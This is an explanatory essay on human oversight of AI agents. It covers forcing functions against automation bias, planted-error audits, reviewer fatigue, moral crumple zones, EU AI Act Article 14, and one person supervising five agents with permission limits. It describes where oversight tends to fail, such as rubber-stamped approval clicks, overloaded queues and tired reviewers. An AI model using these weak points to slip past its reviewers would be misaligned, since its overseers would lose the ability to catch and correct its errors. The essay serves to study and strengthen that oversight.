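People judge a question differently once they have seen a machine's answer. A cognitive forcing function is a design that interrupts this by making people think before they accept the answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 people, who had to find and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a picture of a meal. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. Some participants had to decide before seeing the advice, some waited 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only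 if they clicked a button. Others saw the advice and an explanation straight away.

| Found the right ingredient | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| On all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of people who answered correctly despite bad advice, but people still did far worse on those questions than they did with no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that people lost about as much by doubting good advice as they gained by doubting bad advice. The trade is worthwhile where following bad advice does more harm than losing a little accuracy on other questions. People also liked and trusted the AI less in the conditions where they resisted its mistakes best, so a company that designs for user satisfaction has a reason to leave the forcing designs out.

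Later results are mixed. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some with deliberate errors. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions led to the least over-reliance, and "what if" questions about changing a step led to the most, although people found the "what if" questions more helpful. Neither kind of question differed reliably from asking nothing. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants, the questions about assumptions were associated with less accurate feedback, so their advantage is in doubt.

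*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work suggesting that such designs can even make automation bias worse.

A 30-second wait before each of 60 approvals takes half an hour, so it is practical for only a few decisions. Any added steps should slow down accepting an AI's suggestion, not correcting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort.

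### Planted errors

Because people miss more targets when targets are rare, many airport scanners use software called threat image projection, which adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Screeners learn immediately that it was a test, whether or not they reported the weapon. They see threats more often and get feedback that real work seldom gives them, and the software records how many they catch.

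The same method could work for an agent's output. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 entries, ten of which are wrong. The ideal reviewer in the earlier example would miss 87% of the errors and find about one. Adding 100 planted errors raises the share of faulty entries to 10%. The same reviewer would then miss 50% and find five of the ten real errors. However, the reviewer would also raise about 18 false alarms instead of fewer than one, and would have 100 more entries to read. This assumes that reviewers cannot tell planted errors from real ones and respond to both in the same way.

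Some evidence suggests that feedback of this kind helps. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people found more silent defects after the researchers showed them the ones they had missed, but the study had no comparison group without feedback. It is unknown whether regularly planting defects keeps supervisors of agents alert over months.

Planted errors are better established as a way to measure oversight. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies report what share of planted flaws, such as code with a hidden back door, gets past every layer of checking. Testing only the human reviewers would miss most of the problem because they see so few of the records. Anthropic's staff review about 50 records of agent activity a week, which the paper estimates is under 0.01% of the total.

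A score from planted errors covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant, and in the coding experiment people noticed some types of defect far more often than others. Small samples are also almost useless, because a reviewer who catches six of ten planted errors may have a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Someone has to remove every planted error afterwards, since a false price left in a budget is a real mistake. Mitchell and colleagues call such tests a form of workplace surveillance and add that managers may use the results to judge staff. Reviewers would then have reason to look for planted errors instead of real ones.

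### Breaks, rotation and practice without AI

The watchkeeping experiments support short sessions and breaks, at least for continuous watching. The evidence for rotation comes from flight simulation. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, in which people at first detected few failures of an automated engine monitor. They then did the monitoring by hand for ten minutes, and when the automation took over again, they detected significantly more failures.

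For someone with several agents, the equivalent would be to do a task by hand occasionally. This could also preserve skill, and Reid and colleagues suggest reserving a share of decisions for people partly for that reason. The supervisor loses the time the agent would have saved. If a bookkeeper enters five of the week's 50 invoices herself, at ten minutes each, she gives up 50 minutes. No study has shown how much practice is enough to keep a supervisor of agents competent.

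Breaks don't help if requests pile up in the meantime. Reid and colleagues propose limiting how much each reviewer has to check in a given period. When the queue exceeds the limit, the system must slow down, pause less important agents or bring in another reviewer. Agents will therefore sometimes stand idle, which is probably why pressure to deliver tends to override such limits. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* described almost abandoning review under that pressure.

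### The full inventory

Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 mechanisms in six categories. They draw most of these from research on other kinds of automation, mark two as their own proposals and test none of them. The table sorts the mechanisms by whether anyone appears to have tested them on people who use or supervise AI systems.

| Category | Some test with AI | Apparently untested with AI agents |
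|---|---|---|
| Friction | Recording a view first; choosing when to see the answer (both mixed); questions about reasoning (unclear); approval before risky actions (weak) | |
| Design of decisions | Limits on what an agent may do alone (weak when the limit is "ask"); automated checks (strong for obvious dangers); clearer displays (faster, no more accurate) | Batch review compared with step-by-step approval |
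| Monitoring the reviewer | Planted errors (useful for measurement) | Acting on signs such as shorter reviews or fewer refusals; tracking requests for evidence (new proposal); checking whether the agent's style changes as the reviewer tires (new proposal); auditing past decisions |
| Training | | Practice without AI; lessons in which errors to expect; learning to notice one's own lapses |
| Workload | | Breaks, rotation and shifts |
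| Roles | Choosing reviewers who know the subject (linked to better results) | Keeping reviewers separate from those who gain from approval; dropping targets that reward volume |

An untested measure may still be sensible, and relieving a tired reviewer needs no trial to justify it. But an organisation should not treat a long list of untested measures as proof that its oversight works. It could test several of them with little effort by comparing how many planted errors reviewers catch before and after each measure is introduced.

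### Knowledge, observation, control and intervention

A person needs Passi and Singh's four components of effective oversight (knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention) before any of these remedies can help.

A case from their laboratory fieldwork shows how the four depend on each other. The biologists wanted an agent to label each moment of a fruit fly's leg movement as "stance", when the leg is on the ground, or "swing", when it is in the air. Ryo, the lead researcher, looked at a plot of the positions of the left and right front legs instead of reading the agent's log. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If that doesn't happen, something has already gone wrong.

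Ryo could use the plot only because he knew how flies walk. The plot showed him something a scrolling log would have hidden. He had control because the task could specify a visible cutoff, a speed above which the leg counted as moving, and restrict the labels to periods when the fly was walking. He could intervene because he could check the plot before the agent produced its final labels.

Even this check can miss errors. The programming language Python starts counting at zero and MATLAB starts at one, so an agent that passes data between them carelessly can shift every label by one video frame. The program will still run and the plot will still look plausible. Ryo knew to look for this, but someone without that knowledge would probably have approved the result, even with the same plot and a stop button.

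Better tools cannot supply all four components. Passi and Singh want organisations that adopt agents to decide who may halt an agent, withdraw its passwords or demand a rerun, and to give those people time and training. They also want organisations to secure access to the relevant records before buying a system, because a vendor may not hand them over after a failure.

### Moral crumple zones

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) used the term "moral crumple zone" for the operator nearest to an automated system, who takes the blame when it fails despite having had little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, and blaming the operator similarly protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

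Passi and Singh apply the idea to users of AI agents. When OpenAI introduced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", because the software asks permission before consequential actions and lets people interrupt it. If the user approves an action that does damage, the approval looks like consent, but it is weak evidence that the user could tell what they were approving or had time to find out.

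The operator in the Tempe crash partly fits the description, because Uber had switched off the car's own emergency braking and left the task to her, but she was also looking at a phone. A lawyer who files invented cases without looking them up fits it much less well, because the check was easy and the lawyer had time to do it. To decide how much blame is fair, an investigator could ask which of the four components the person had. Someone who had all four and did not use them is responsible in the ordinary sense.

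### What Article 14 asks of overseers

European law puts several of these requirements into words. The EU's AI Act has strict rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose between job applicants. Article 14 requires the makers of such systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), the overseer must be able to:

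- understand what the system can and cannot do
- stay alert to automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or override it
- stop it

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to give this job to competent, trained staff with enough authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them until late 2027. Most of the manager's personal agents would fall outside them anyway, though one that ranked job applicants would probably be covered.

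The clause on automation bias calls for overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely too much on the output. Awareness is a weak remedy, as Skitka's experiment with students showed. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help. That figure shows that trained professionals remain vulnerable, though not that the AI made them worse overall.

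The law's effect will therefore depend on what regulators accept as sufficient. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the article into questions for employers, for example whether more than one person oversees each case, which design choices reduce automation bias, and whether overseers can adjust a ranking themselves. An employer could answer all of these well on paper without showing how many bad rankings its overseers catch.

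### Whether oversight rules protect faulty systems

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight of algorithms can do harm. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), he compared 41 government policies on human oversight with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people generally could not perform the functions the policies gave them. He argued that if a government adopts a faulty algorithm and points to the official who reviews its decisions, the public gets a false sense of security, and neither the vendor nor the agency has to answer for the fault. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works before adopting it.

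Defenders of Article 14 reply that it requires more than a person's presence. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts it with the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" and so seems to be satisfied once a person takes part. Under Article 14, rubber-stamping the output would not count as effective oversight. Someone who watches a system and can step in may therefore protect people better than someone who formally signs every decision.

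*An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) gives further reasons for requiring oversight, including dignity, accountability and the fact that people trust an AI system more when they know a person is involved. The last reason supports Green as much as it answers him, because the extra trust is misplaced if the person rarely catches errors.

The defenders are right about the wording of the law, and Green's objection concerns what people can do. Article 14 could meet his demand if regulators required evidence, such as the share of planted errors that overseers catch under a normal workload. Without that evidence, a company can comply only in appearance. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes approval steps that record a click but cannot change the action that follows. When its author audited an approval queue in their own coding system, the queue failed.

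### One person with five agents

The manager now has five personal agents and no colleague or safety department to watch them. The agents' passwords and permissions block the actions in the "never" column below, because they might not follow an instruction.

| Agent | Does alone | Stops and asks | Never | What the manager checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Sorts messages; sends routine replies after a ten-minute delay | Before promising work or discussing prices | Forwards passwords or payment requests to other agents | The list of sent messages, twice a day |
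| Calendar | Books meetings inside the company | When a weekday and date disagree | Deletes other people's events | The coming week, each morning |
| Travel | Searches and holds refundable bookings | Before any non-refundable purchase | Pays anyone other than approved airlines and hotels | The whole trip beside the original invitation |
| Spreadsheet | Enters ordinary invoices | When a document will not open | Changes a supplier's bank details | Ten invoices entered by hand on Fridays |
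| Research | Searches and summarises | When the question could mean two things | Sends anything outside the company | Its recommendation, after writing down a view |

Few actions fall under "stops and asks", because people in Yan's study approved most of the requests that reached them that way. A small program checks dates, so it would have stopped the Lisbon invitation for "Tuesday, 4/6" at the calendar if the email agent had passed on the weekday. The email agent therefore attaches the original sentence to every booking it requests. The travel agent's list of approved payees would have blocked the hotel deposit that a stranger requested, and the rule about documents would have caught the budget that used last year's price.

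On Fridays the manager enters ten randomly chosen invoices by hand before looking at the agent's entries. The manager therefore commits to an answer first, keeps in practice and gets a small sample of the agent's accuracy. If 2% of entries are wrong, ten invoices have only an 18% chance of including an error, but over eight weeks the chance rises to 80%. Any invoice large enough for an error to do serious damage is checked individually, whatever the sample shows.

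Before opening the research agent's recommendation, the manager writes down which option looks better and why. After reading it, the manager opens two of its sources. This takes a few minutes, so the manager does it only for choices that matter. Planted errors are harder to arrange alone, because the manager would remember them. A colleague could put one false figure into a copy of the Friday spreadsheet each week and reveal it after the review, but it would take months to learn much from how many the manager catches.

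Suppose the plans and calendar take 10 minutes each morning, questions from the agents 12 minutes a day, and the two checks of sent email 10 minutes a day. With half an hour a week each for the Friday invoices and research, supervision takes about three hours and 40 minutes a week. If the five agents save less time than that, or if a busy week leaves no time for supervision, the manager would do better to switch off the agent whose mistakes are hardest to check than to keep all five and skip the checks.
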